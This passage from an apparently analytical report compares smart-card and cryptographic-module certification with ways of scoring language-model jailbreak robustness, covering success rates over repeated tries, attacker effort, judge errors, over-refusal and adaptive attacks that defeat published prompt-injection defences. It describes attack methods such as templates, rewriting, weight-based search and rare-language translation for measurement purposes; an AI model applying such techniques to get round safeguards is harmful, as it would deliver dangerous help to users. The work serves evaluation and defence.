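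### One attack on a chip

European evaluators rate smart cards with a different table, published by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The latest version, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), was endorsed by national certification authorities but not yet legally binding when it came out. It scores every attack twice, once for identification and once for exploitation. Identification is the work of finding the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another card using the first attacker's instructions. Evaluators add the two scores. The split matters to a bank because an attack that took experts months to find may be easy for criminals to repeat once the instructions are online.

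Thiebeauld (2015) scored an attack that recovers an encryption key from a security chip by statistical analysis of many measurements. His points match those in ENISA's 2025 table:

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Less than a month: 3 | Less than a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
| Samples needed | Fewer than ten: 0 | Fewer than ten: 0 |
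| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The attack scores 26 points. In ENISA's bands, a score of 25 to 30 means that the chip resists attackers of Moderate potential. VAN.5 requires resistance to attackers of High potential, so a maker who wanted that rating would have to improve the chip until the attack scored at least 31.

Six of the 26 points come from closely guarded design information the attacker needs. If that information leaked, the score would fall to 20, and the same chip would resist only Basic attackers. The score also depends on the price of equipment, which ENISA's guideline classes as standard up to €10,000 and specialised from €10,000 to €200,000. If the necessary instruments became cheap enough to count as standard, the score would fall by another four points. Hériveaux thought someone could reproduce his attack with equipment costing less than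 $10,000.

The meaning of the number also depends on the table used. Suppose that finding the attack took three weeks and that anyone can buy the chip. The general Common Criteria table then gives 4 points for time, 6 for expertise, 11 for knowledge, 0 for opportunity and 4 for equipment. The total is 25, or Beyond High, so a chip that falls short of VAN.5 on the smart-card scale would reach it on the general one. For larger devices with protective casings, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) has a third table, on which High begins at 35. Scoring jailbreaks this way would require a table made for jailbreaks.

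ENISA's rules also allow for testers having less time than attackers. ENISA expects the testing of a new chip for VAN.5 to take about three person-months, while a real attacker may have years. Evaluators can therefore stop once they have recovered part of a key, and estimate how long the rest would take. They can also ask the maker for "open samples", which let them run their own test software or switch off some of the defences. They then calculate the score twice, first by estimating the effort for an attacker without an open sample, and then by taking their own effort and adding up to nine points for the difficulty of obtaining one. The lower total normally counts. However, the evaluators rate the attack as impractical if it could not be done in a useful time without the sample, such samples are not freely available, and the maker formally declares that users cannot reach the function concerned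 on products already in the field.

This arrangement would suit language models well. A developer could give testers a model with its filters switched off, and the testers could adjust the score to account for that help. Without the adjustment, the developer could fairly object that no outsider would have such access.

The maker can challenge the evaluators' points before certification, and the certification body decides if they cannot agree.

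### Cryptographic modules, patches and the queue

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that does a product's encryption and protects its keys. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use modules validated under FIPS 140, a government standard with four levels. For hardware, Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible traces, and Level 3 requires that the module erase its keys when someone opens a cover. Laboratories mostly check a module against a list of requirements, whereas evaluators at the higher levels of Common Criteria are supposed to look for new attacks.

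The maker of a cryptographic module hires an accredited laboratory, which tests the module and reports to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (NIST, 2016). NIST runs the programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The programme's reviewers question the laboratory about its report before they issue a certificate. The maker chooses and pays the laboratory, but a laboratory that passed bad modules would risk its accreditation.

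A validation covers only the version the laboratory tested. When the maker patches the module, the new version isn't validated until the laboratory and the reviewers have processed the change. They can do this quickly if the laboratory confirms that the patch does not affect security, and fixes for publicly listed vulnerabilities have a faster route. Bigger changes need new tests, and a thorough redesign counts as a new module. Until a patched version is validated, an agency may have to choose between that version and a validated one with a known vulnerability. A 2025 policy from FedRAMP, which clears cloud services for federal use, lets providers run patched versions of validated modules in some circumstances.

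The reviewers have long been slow, and NIST's *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* acknowledges that the programme has struggled to keep pace. The programme began accepting modules under the current edition of the standard, FIPS 140-3, in 2022 and had validated only 19 by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. It then issued interim certificates after a less rigorous review. These last two years instead of the usual five, according to *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* by the test laboratory atsec.

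The queue has shortened since the summer. Lawlor (2025) reported 236 modules in process in September 2025, with an estimated 15 people handling them, and sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) recorded 244 on July 24, 2026. NIST's *Modules in Process List* (2026) showed 181 on November 30. The list names 172 of them, and only 13 were waiting for a review to begin. Nine of those had started waiting since late October. The other four, all solid-state drives from SK hynix companies, had been waiting for 11 to 16 months. A review cannot start until the laboratory has paid a fee, so a shortage of reviewers may not be the reason for the delay.

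Most makers therefore seem to wait weeks for a reviewer, but the review itself takes much longer. SafeLogic submitted a software module on May 19, 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and it was still on NIST's list more than six months later. Laboratories cause some of the delay, since about 50 of the modules on the list were waiting for their laboratories to answer the reviewers' comments.

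### A certified chip with weak keys

In October 2017, a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic announced that many security chips made by the German company Infineon had been generating weak encryption keys since 2012 or earlier. The chips, used in identity cards, laptops and login tokens, had Common Criteria certificates, and some affected products had FIPS 140 validations. The flaw became known as ROCA, short for "return of Coppersmith's attack".

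The keys were for RSA, a widely used form of encryption. An RSA public key contains a number *N*, which is the product of two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*. Anyone who can work out the primes from *N* has the private key, so a chip must choose them unpredictably. Random numbers are rarely prime, and testing one after another is slow on a small chip. Infineon's software saved time by choosing only primes of the form

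*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*),

where *k* and *a* are random and *M* is the product of the first several dozen primes or more. A number of this form is never divisible by any of those small primes, so the chip has fewer bad candidates to reject. But the form also leaves much less to chance. In a 2,048-bit key each prime is 1,024 bits long, yet the choice of *k* and *a* supplied only about 300 bits of randomness.

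Nobody could guess 300 random bits directly, but the mathematician Don Coppersmith had published a method in 1996 that quickly finds *p* from its remainder after division by a known number, if that number is at least about a quarter as long as *N*. *M* was almost twice as long as necessary, so the researchers replaced it with a smaller number that divides it and was still long enough. This left only about 2^34, or 17 billion, remainders to try. Nemec, Sys and colleagues wrote in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017) that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take at most about 100 years on a single processor core, and that an attacker could split the work among thousands of cores. They estimated the cost at $20,000 to $40,000 in rented computing. The attacker needed only the public key, not the card. Estonia had about 750,000 affected identity cards in use and suspended their digital certificates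 that November until the holders updated them.

The researchers had only the chips' output to study, although the evaluators had been entitled to see the design. For a study published in 2016, some of these researchers had generated more than 60 million keys with 22 software libraries and 16 kinds of smart card, and had found that the product that made a public key could often be identified statistically. They followed up on Infineon's keys because the pattern in them was strange. Nemec and colleagues argued that keeping such designs secret delays the discovery of flaws, even when experts have certified the designs.

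Infineon replied that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had certified the function, and that nobody knew of or found a mathematical weakness during certification. The evaluation's defenders have other good points. Common Criteria do not cover the mathematical strength of encryption algorithms, and BSI routinely states in its certification reports that it does not rate it. Smart-card evaluations concentrate on getting secrets out of the chip, for example with lasers or power measurements, and ROCA did not show any failure there. The chip generated keys exactly as designed. A certificate can also only describe resistance to attacks that someone knew how to look for at the time.

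These points are a better defense of the certificate's wording than of its usefulness. People with Estonian identity cards needed keys that strangers could not compute, and would reasonably have expected a certified chip to make them. Attack-potential scores have the same weakness, because evaluators score only the attacks they think of and may miss one that is much easier than any on their list.

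### Rules for testers

Anti-malware programs resemble hosted language models more closely than safes or chips do. They change daily, many depend on the vendor's servers, and their licences may forbid testing or publishing the results. Vendors and testing laboratories founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008, after years of arguments about unfair tests. In 2018 its members adopted a standard for how testers and vendors should treat each other.

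A tester who follows the AMTSO standard publishes a plan, notifies the vendors whose products are in the test, and discloses how the test makes money. Vendors can check that their products are set up correctly, and can comment on the results or dispute them. AMTSO then reports whether the test complied. The standard does not specify which malware to use or what score is good enough. Readers therefore learn that the vendors had a fair hearing, but have to judge from the plan whether the attacks were realistic.

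NSS Labs, a Texan testing company, was an AMTSO member but opposed the standard. A security vendor, CrowdStrike, had already sued NSS in February 2017 to stop it from publishing test results, arguing that NSS had breached the licence by obtaining CrowdStrike's software through a reseller. A federal judge in Delaware refused to block publication, and NSS released the results.

In September 2018 NSS sued AMTSO, CrowdStrike, Symantec and ESET under American competition law. It alleged that the vendors had agreed to boycott laboratories that did not follow AMTSO's standard, and that they used their licences to stop independent tests. AMTSO denied this and said its standard was voluntary and made testing fairer. One legal question was whether AMTSO could claim the protection that American law gives to standards bodies. The Department of Justice told the court in 2019 that this depended partly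 on whether AMTSO balanced its members' interests, and that the judge should not assume it did.

No court decided whether there had been a boycott. NSS and CrowdStrike settled in 2019, and NSS retracted its 2017 results, saying the test was incomplete and that it had not configured the product properly. NSS dropped the rest of the case that December and closed in October 2020, citing the pandemic.

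The retraction suggests that vendors need a chance to check how a tester has set up their product. But if vendors can refuse access to anyone whose rules they dislike, they can use a standard about fairness to choose their testers. A standard for language models could avoid this by giving developers the right to see the test plan and respond to the results, but not to prevent the test.

### Limits, versions and expiry dates

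UL and Common Criteria keep testing manageable by assuming an attacker with limited time and tools. UL's testers can stop after 15 minutes, and a chip's evaluators after about three months, because the rating doesn't cover attackers who exceed the limits for its class or level. FIPS 140 limits the attacker less directly, through the protections that each level requires. AMTSO lets the tester choose the attacks, so readers have to check the test plan to find out which ones the tester used.

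Only the first two schemes measure the effort an attack takes. A FIPS 140 level describes a module's protection, and anti-malware tests usually report the share of attacks that a product blocked. That share can be high even when the remaining attacks are easy to find. In the university researchers' jailbreak test, for example, more attempts would have turned many resisted requests into successful attacks.

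All four schemes give results for a named version or model, but they differ more in how long a result lasts. FIPS 140 validations and Common Criteria certificates normally expire after five years. A safe's label has no expiry date, although burglars can now buy better cordless grinders than testers had when they rated older safes. Anti-malware laboratories repeat their tests several times a year because the products and the malware change quickly.

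Under ENISA's rules, when evaluators invent a new kind of attack, the time they spend developing it initially adds to the chip's score. After a date set by the certification body, that time no longer counts, because other attackers can be expected to know the method. The score can therefore fall between one evaluation and the next even if the maker has changed nothing.

Five years would be far too long for a language model. The time needed for an evaluation is a harder problem. Three months of testing followed by six months of government review is tolerable for a chip that will be on sale for years, but a developer that replaced its model after six months would receive a certificate for a model it no longer offered.

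## What should a robustness score for a language model measure?

Before researchers attacked language models, they attacked image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes such as "cat" and "dog". An attacker could change each pixel of a photograph only slightly, often by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, so that the picture still looked much the same to a person. The attack succeeded if the program then gave the wrong label. These rules were simple enough that any laboratory could set the same limit on attackers and count the same kind of failure.

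Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models have no fixed rules for what an attacker may do or what counts as a successful attack. Attackers can write anything, at any length and over many turns. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and non-experts struggle to tell whether a model's instructions for building a bomb would work. Counting every harmful output as a failure would also be a mistake, because a user who pastes in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it learns nothing new.

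Rando and colleagues recommend that scientific researchers focus on narrow, formally defined problems, though they admit that a decade of work on the image problem has not solved it. A standard can follow their advice by specifying the requests, the attacks and what counts as success. The score will then be repeatable, but it will cover only what the standard specifies.

### Counting successes

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed under a stated protocol. The name is misleading, according to Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, because most studies count requests. They try each harmful request several times and call it a success if any of the tries works. If every try has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

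1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A 1% chance per try becomes about 10% over 10 tries and 63% over 100. Over 1,000 tries, success is almost certain.

Published comparisons have ignored how many tries each attack gets. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study of Meta's Llama 2 that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study's method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the rival had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the two figures cannot show which method was better.

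The same team then tested the effect of repetition alone by sending 160 requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and the randomness setting turned up. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had tried 17 jailbreak methods on that model, also with about 50 tries, and the best had scored 88%. The two studies used different judges (the people or programs that decide whether an attack succeeded), so the gap means little. But many of the other methods had scored below 60%, which suggests that they added nothing beyond repetition. Some of the requests were also barely harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, and a model might reasonably answer those on the first try.

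Changing the number of responses allowed can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attacks on Vicuna, an older open-weight model. One attack rewrote the request and succeeded on 64% of requests with up to 25 responses. The other used a fictional scenario and succeeded on 32% with a single response. When they allowed both attacks at most five responses, the success rate fell to 16% for rewriting and rose to 66% for the fictional scenario. They also cut the number of separate searches that the rewriting attack could run, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

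The formula applies to one request at a time. Suppose half the requests on a list have a 2% chance of success per try and the other half cannot succeed at all. The average is still 1%, but after 100 tries the success rate is 43% instead of 63%, because more tries don't help with the second half. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes how success on any single problem quickly approaches certainty as tries increase, while the average over many problems can rise much more slowly because a few are very hard.

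A standard should require success rates measured at several numbers of tries, and should not accept predictions for more tries than were tested. Some researchers fit a curve to the results of about a hundred tries and use it to predict the results of a thousand, which would save testers money. But *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that success rates did not follow a power law, the simple curve that earlier work had reported.

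### When every attack fails

If each attack has a chance *p* of working, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest plausible *p* after *n* failures, testers usually set this expression equal to 5% and solve for *p*, which gives about 3/*n*. If 1,000 attacks all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3%.

If the true rate were at that bound, 0.3%, an attacker who made another 1,000 tries would have a 95% chance of at least one success. The bound holds only if the tries are independent. If a tester uses ten rewordings of each of 100 attacks, and the rewordings of an attack tend to fail together, the 1,000 tries may provide little more evidence than 100 would, and the bound rises to about 3%.

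Most importantly, the bound covers only attacks drawn in the same way. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 test in which the research organisation FAR.AI tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI was looking for a universal jailbreak, one that a user can apply to most harmful requests in a domain, and found none. But AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak did get help with cyberattacks from the same model. Both results can be right, because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target.

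### Counting effort

If a protocol allows ten attempts, an attack success rate counts a model that fails on the first attempt the same as one that fails on the tenth. Scores that measure the attacker's effort are meant to distinguish the two.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how many hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts jailbroke both on requests about biological misuse, but the first took 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The time needed depends heavily on the kind of request. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies put it at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

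The number of hours an expert takes to break a model is easy to understand, but it depends on the expert's skill as well as the model's robustness. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. The time also depends on luck. If an expert has the same chance of a breakthrough in every hour, a single success after seven hours is compatible with a long-run average between about two hours and more than 270. Ten independent teams averaging seven hours would narrow the range to between four and 15 hours. Few testers could afford ten expert teams for every model, so a standard based on hours would have to use broad bands.

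Timm and colleagues count money instead. They imagine an attacker who draws combinations of known techniques at random and tests them one at a time. The attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. Survivors face a longer test of 103 requests, which is enough to distinguish, most of the time, a jailbreak that works on 85% of requests from one that works on 75%. The estimated cost is roughly

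price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one passes.

They then raise the estimate if the successful combinations are nearly identical, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten different ideas.

The estimated cost of an attack depends on how efficiently the attacker is assumed to spend money. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks was estimated to cost $581 with the eight-request screen and about $6,200 without it. Timm and colleagues found that such choices changed the amounts but not the order of the models. The estimates include payments to the developer for using the model, but not wages or the cost of building the attack tools. They are therefore better for ranking models than for predicting how much a criminal would spend.

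If no combination works, the method gives only a lower limit, based on the same 3/*n* rule. The limit was $14,200 for every model and domain in which the random search found nothing. That figure depends on how far the testers searched, so two models with the same score may differ greatly in robustness.

### Counting computation

Cryptographers describe a code's strength by its work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to jailbreaks by counting the arithmetic operations in each attack. They used the standard estimate of about two operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, that a model processes. The count included the model under attack, any model that helped the attacker, and the judge.

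One study tested three kinds of attack on ten open-weight models, none with more than 8 billion parameters. The first used the model's internal calculations to search for text that would break it, which requires access to the weights. The second had another language model rewrite the request after each failure, and the third applied stock templates. Each attack had up to ten queries for each of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and the researchers repeated every experiment ten times. They plotted the success rate against the computation used and noted how much computation it took to reach 50%.

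For three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, the results were:

| Parameters | Operations to reach 50% success, search using the weights (trillions) | Operations to reach 50% success, templates (trillions) | Success rate within ten queries, templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 22.8 | 94% |

Larger models were barely more resistant to templates when measured by success rate. Breaking the largest model with templates took almost three times as much computation as breaking the smallest, and searching with the weights took 20 times as much. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each search step takes about 15 times as much computation. Most of the twentyfold increase therefore comes from running a bigger model, and the attacker may have needed only slightly more steps.

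A robustness score averaged over attacks or harms can hide large differences between them. Extra safety training for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model cut the success rate of the rewriting attack from 98% to 75%, but the success rate of the search using the model's weights rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training used natural language, whereas the search finds odd strings of text. The effort needed to break the safety-trained model with templates also differed about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment the hardest to elicit and cybercrime the easiest.

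A work factor suits cryptography because nobody knows how to break a good code with much less computation, but such shortcuts do exist for jailbreaks. A person may spend a week inventing a template that then needs hardly any computation, and this score doesn't count that time. An attacker can also run the search on a model whose weights are public and use the result on a closed one. In a small test of this kind of transfer, strings found on another model succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B (the paper gives two different names for the source model). Even the compute-intensive searches took only 3 to 10 hours on one graphics card for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request.

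Testers often cannot calculate how many operations an attack on a closed model takes, because developers often keep the number of parameters secret. The model also runs on the developer's computers, so the price per query and the rate limits constrain an attacker more than the amount of computation does. Computation is a useful measure for comparing attacks on open-weight models in a laboratory, but money and time are better measures for a hosted service.

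### Scoring a jailbreak like an attack on a chip

Common Criteria evaluators combine several kinds of effort in their attack-potential table. Suppose that an expert finds a universal jailbreak in seven hours, using a laptop, public information and an ordinary paid account that the developer might close. On the general table, the attack would score:

| Factor | Imagined jailbreak | Points |
|---|---|---|
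| Elapsed time | Less than a day | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| Total | | 7 |

Even a Basic attacker can carry out an attack that scores seven points, so the model would not qualify for any level of resistance. If the search had taken a month and the risk of detection had made the window of opportunity "moderate", the total would be 14, just enough for VAN.3.

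The elapsed-time factor works poorly for jailbreaks because the table gives no points for attacks that take up to a day. AISI's two systems would both score zero, even though one required about 40 times as much expert time as the other. A table for jailbreaks would need steps for minutes and hours. The equipment factor is also of little use when a laptop is enough, although testers could replace it with money spent on queries or on a second model that writes the attacks. Such a model also makes expertise harder to score, since a layman may be able to use it in place of skill that once took years to acquire.

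The window of opportunity is harder to adapt. For a hosted model, it depends less on samples than on how quickly the developer notices the attack, closes the account and repairs the weakness. These defences deserve credit, but they can change overnight even if the model doesn't. Knowledge of the product transfers best, because a tester who had received details of the filters in confidence could add points for them, just as a chip evaluator does.

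A jailbreak can also succeed partly. An attacker who extracts a chip's key has fully succeeded, but a jailbreak may work on 60% of requests, or give answers that are only half useful. Evaluators would need to set a minimum level of success before scoring the effort an attack takes. For a universal jailbreak, they would also have to score the effort of finding it separately from the effort of repeating it, as ENISA does for attacks on smart cards.

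### When the judge is wrong

All these scores depend on the judge, which decides whether each attack succeeded. Developers and researchers usually use software as the judge, because a test can produce more responses than people could read. The crudest judges search for refusal phrases and count any response without one as a successful attack.

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small models and compared three automated judges. One attack translated requests into languages that were rare in the models' training data. It succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to a judge that looked for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier and 2.7% according to a language model that followed a written scoring guide. When they examined 50 of the responses, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. No judge was always the strictest. For the fictional-scenario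 attack, the classifier found no successes, while the language-model judge found a success rate of 37.3%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger check against human labels. The researchers attacked four open-weight models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. People then rated a sample of the responses that StrongREJECT, an automated judge, had flagged as harmful. From that sample, the researchers selected equal numbers of responses that people had rated harmful and harmless, and gave them to four other judges. On average, those judges were only slightly more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing.

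Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports both 6,642 and 6,442 human-labelled responses, but its two batches, of 2,370 and 4,272, add up to 6,642. It counts 1,437 responses as harmful and 5,205 as harmless, but gives the percentages as 78% and 22%, which is the wrong way round. If the counts are right, people agreed with only about 22% of StrongREJECT's flags. This fits the paper's statement that responses became scarcer towards the harmful end of the rating scale. The judges' average accuracy on the full set of requests is 57% in the text and 53% in a caption.

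The pre-filtering matters more than the misprints. People saw only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, so the study does not measure how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed. The filter also removed the plain refusals, which judges classify easily. Suppose that 95% of all responses are plain refusals that a judge always classifies correctly, and that it is right half the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy would be 97.5%, so the paper's result is compatible with earlier reports of accurate judges. It is also unknown whether judges do as badly on the closed models of late 2026.

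The finding is still serious, because attacks with many tries tend to find the responses that judges get wrong. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 harmless responses is 63%. The formula for repeated tries applies both to the judge's mistakes and to real successes. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 tries per request. In the paper's main example, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. Having judges vote helped less, because nearly all the judges sometimes made the same mistake.

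### Correcting the score

If testers know how often a judge errs, they can correct the success rate. A judge's false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes, and its false-negative rate is the share of successful attacks that it misses. The observed success rate is therefore

true rate × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate.

Rearranging this, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

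true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate).

Suppose a judge reports an attack success rate of 10%, and its false positive rate is 8% and its false negative rate is 20%. The true success rate is (0.10 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08 − 0.20), or about 2.8%. More than two-thirds of the reported successes were false positives.

Testers have to estimate the error rates from a human-labelled sample, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting a confidence interval with the corrected rate. The interval here would be wide. If the 8% came from 16 mistakes in 200 failed attacks, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 5% to nearly 13%. At 5%, the corrected success rate is 6.7%. Above 10%, it is negative, which is impossible and shows that the test cannot distinguish real successes from the judge's mistakes.

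The correction fails when the judge does no better than chance, because the two error rates then add up to about 100% and the formula divides by almost zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the corrected figure becomes unstable as a judge approaches this point. Reusing one set of error rates for several models also assumes that both rates are the same for every model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both truly succeed half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured success rates are still 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

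FAR.AI's test shows how much a judge's errors can matter for a pass mark. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, the automated judge had 2.3% false positives and 23.6% false negatives. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if the judge counted successes on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. According to the formula, a jailbreak with an observed success rate of 75% really works about 98% of the time. In biology, the judge missed 33% of successes, so even a jailbreak that worked on every request would be expected to score only about 67% and fall short of the threshold. The 33% is based on only 60 successes, and reaching the threshold was possible, since an expert's attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. But missed successes may help explain why the random search found none in biology for any model.

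The labelled sample also included 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. After a second review, people counted none of them as successful attacks, so testers can't use the sample to measure how many successes the judge misses on those two models. Models that resist better provide fewer examples for checking the judge, and testers may have to collect successes by other means, such as attacking a version with its filters turned off.

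A judge must also be independent of the product. Rando and colleagues point out that a developer could use the tester's judge as an output filter and block everything it flagged. The model would then get a perfect score even if it still gave harmful answers that the judge fails to recognise.

### The cost of refusing

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect robustness score, so testers also need to measure over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks "How to kill a python process". Python is a programming language, and the programmer only wants to stop a program.

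*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 models and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. These over-refusal rates had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how often the models complied with harmful requests, so models that refused more harmless requests were not generally safer.

The 21 models differ in training and design, and some distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones better than others. Within a single product, though, a stricter filter will usually block more of both, so a robustness standard should cover both rates, as NIST's face recognition test does.

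Testers should measure both rates on the same version of the model, with the same filters and the same kind of account. Otherwise, a developer could provide a strict version for the attacks and a helpful one for everything else. Testers should also try each harmless request in several wordings. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) notes that most over-refusal tests treat each request separately, so they miss cases where a small change in wording turns an answer into a refusal.

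### What to report beside the score

A minimum standard could use a success rate at a fixed number of tries, because it gives a pass mark that laboratories can check. Buyers would also want to know the least effort that any successful attack took, in money and expert hours. Drawing on the recommendations of Nguyen and colleagues and Chouldechova and colleagues, a standard could require testers to publish the following with either figure:

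- what counted as a success, with examples of responses just above and below the line, and whether the rate counts requests or single tries;
- the success rate after 1, 10, 100 and more tries, and the rate for the same requests without any jailbreak, at the same numbers of tries;
- how testers chose the requests and attacks, and the results for each kind of harm and attack, with the worst result as prominent as the average;
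- what the attackers had, including their time, skill, money, accounts, other models and knowledge of the safeguards;
- the judge's version, its error rates for each model and the number of human labels behind them, with the success rate before and after correction;
- the over-refusal rate, and how much all the results changed when testers repeated the whole test.

Testers could fit this on two pages. They should also keep every response, where the developer's terms and the law allow it, so that someone with a better judge can score them again.

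## Can a test stay valid once its attacks are known?

If the university researchers publish their jailbreaks along with their score, another laboratory can repeat the test, and the developer can check that the successes were real. But the developer can also train the model to refuse those particular jailbreaks, which would improve its next score even if slightly different ones still worked. Anyone who wants dangerous help can also copy the jailbreaks and try them on other models.

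Keeping the jailbreaks secret makes them harder to patch or copy, but readers then cannot tell whether the attacks were strong or whether the test was fair to every model. A developer with a poor score cannot check the result, and a lenient tester is hard to catch.

When a developer hosts the model being tested, it learns the secret attacks as soon as the test begins. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester using the developer's API sends the developer every prompt in readable form. Even if the developer promises not to keep the prompts, they can end up in training data by accident. The paper cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models.

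### Static and adaptive attacks

Leaks and patches matter partly because models that resist known attacks do not usually resist new ones. The main evidence for this is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The creators of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

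The defences' creators had mostly tested them with static attacks, which the tester fixes in advance, or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises based on how the target responds or is defended. In the automated versions, a program proposes attacks, scores the target's responses and revises the most promising attacks. One of the defences, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Its creators had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo, a public test in which an AI assistant does office and travel tasks while reading text that contains injected instructions. The adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Another defence, Circuit Breakers, trains models to resist jailbreaks, and the adaptive attack on it succeeded every time.

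The same search gave these results on AgentDojo with two commercial models:

| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 69% |
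| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | Reruns the task without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A tester who used only that attack could have added a useless filter and reported that no attack succeeded.

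The comparison favours the adaptive attacker in some ways. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, while the static attack was one fixed text, so repetition may explain part of the gap. The search also received the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider would not normally see. But successful searches usually took far fewer than 800 queries, with a median between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence.

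People did even better than the search, with less information. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. Much of this advantage came from having many participants, since the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

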